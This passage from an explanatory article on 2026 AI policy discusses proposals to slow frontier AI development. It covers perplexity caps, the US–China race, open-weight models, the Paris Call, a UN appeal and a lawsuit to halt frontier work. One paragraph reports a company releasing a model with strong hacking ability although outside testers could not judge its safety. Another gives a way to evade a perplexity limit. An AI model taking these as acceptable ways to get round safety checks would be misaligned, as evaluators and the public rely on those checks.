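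Some proposals try to avoid such judgements by limiting something outsiders can measure. Larsen and Dean want independent auditors to check regular reports of how companies use their computing power. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next words, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI better.

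Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support limiting perplexity but think other limits would work better. A company could get around the limit, for instance, by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so predicts ordinary text badly. Pachocki himself pointed out that the measure doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining.

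### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

Amodei rejects a complete pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. In September, President Trump rejected even a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". According to Alberto, the Chinese government called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. This criticism had some basis, because Amodei's essay also called for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China. Those limits would give American companies more time to slow down, but they also make it harder to persuade China to accept a joint agreement.

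ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could slow down somewhat without losing its lead. It puts Chinese companies six to seven months behind and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American advances. They learn by copying proven methods, training on the outputs of American models and reading published research, so they would have less to learn from if American companies released less. Giving up computing power also sets a company back less than it might seem to. If each step in capability takes ten times as much computing power as the last, a company that gives up half of its computing power falls back by only about 0.3 of a step.

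These arguments are reasonable for a slowdown of a few months but weaker for the one or two years that Amodei wants, which could exceed the whole American lead over China. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, so he considers an agreement with China necessary. He would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume, but as slowly as possible without falling behind.

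Models that anyone can download create another difficulty. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates that the best of these, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Developers cannot recall a model's weights once they release them. If the gap stays this small, an American company that withholds a dangerous ability may keep it from the public for only a few months, unless the developers of open models withhold it too.

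A slowdown could also delay medical advances. Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* discussed how an eighteen-month pause might set back cancer cures. Supporters of a slowdown reply that people could go on using existing models, and 80,000 Hours argues that nobody has come close to exhausting what those can do. This reduces the harm but does not eliminate it, because a stronger model might find a treatment that current ones cannot. Medical delay is a weak objection to a six-week slowdown but a much stronger one to a pause of several years, which would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by correspondingly more to be justified.

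### Declarations and a lawsuit

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings of serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits. A signatory could therefore keep every promise without slowing the training of any model. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

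On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight. His appeal is not binding, and governments would still have to decide whether any framework they negotiated should limit the pace of development. The deadline he proposed is also only about a month before the end of 2027, by which time some analysts expect AI to have taken over nearly all AI research.

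On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on the company leaders' own warnings. Filing the suit did not stop any research. A court order to halt would bind the companies, but not developers in China. The same companies also face September's antitrust suit, which alleges that they agreed to slow down.

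### Who controlled the pace

In 2026 individual companies controlled their own decisions fairly well. OpenAI withheld a finished model, and Anthropic postponed an expensive training run. But according to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI had earlier paused its largest training run for a few weeks because an Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Outside testers then said they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. None of these decisions let a company control the pace of the whole field. METR found that development sped up even inside Anthropic while Amodei was calling for a slowdown.

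Leaders of four rival companies endorsed the idea of pacing within days, and Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators in. But by early December the companies had adopted no common limit on training, computing power or the use of AI in research, which supports the critics who consider voluntary steps too weak. The steps were still worth taking, because a government that wanted to enforce a limit would need evaluators and measurements like these.

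Governments have the strongest means of control, since they can license data centres, restrict chips and punish companies that break a limit. The American government chose not to use these powers to slow AI. The two states that matter most did not try to control the pace of AI in 2026, so the year's events do not show that states are unable to do so.

Amodei has said Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Unless a court intervenes, the company can make that decision without anyone else's approval.
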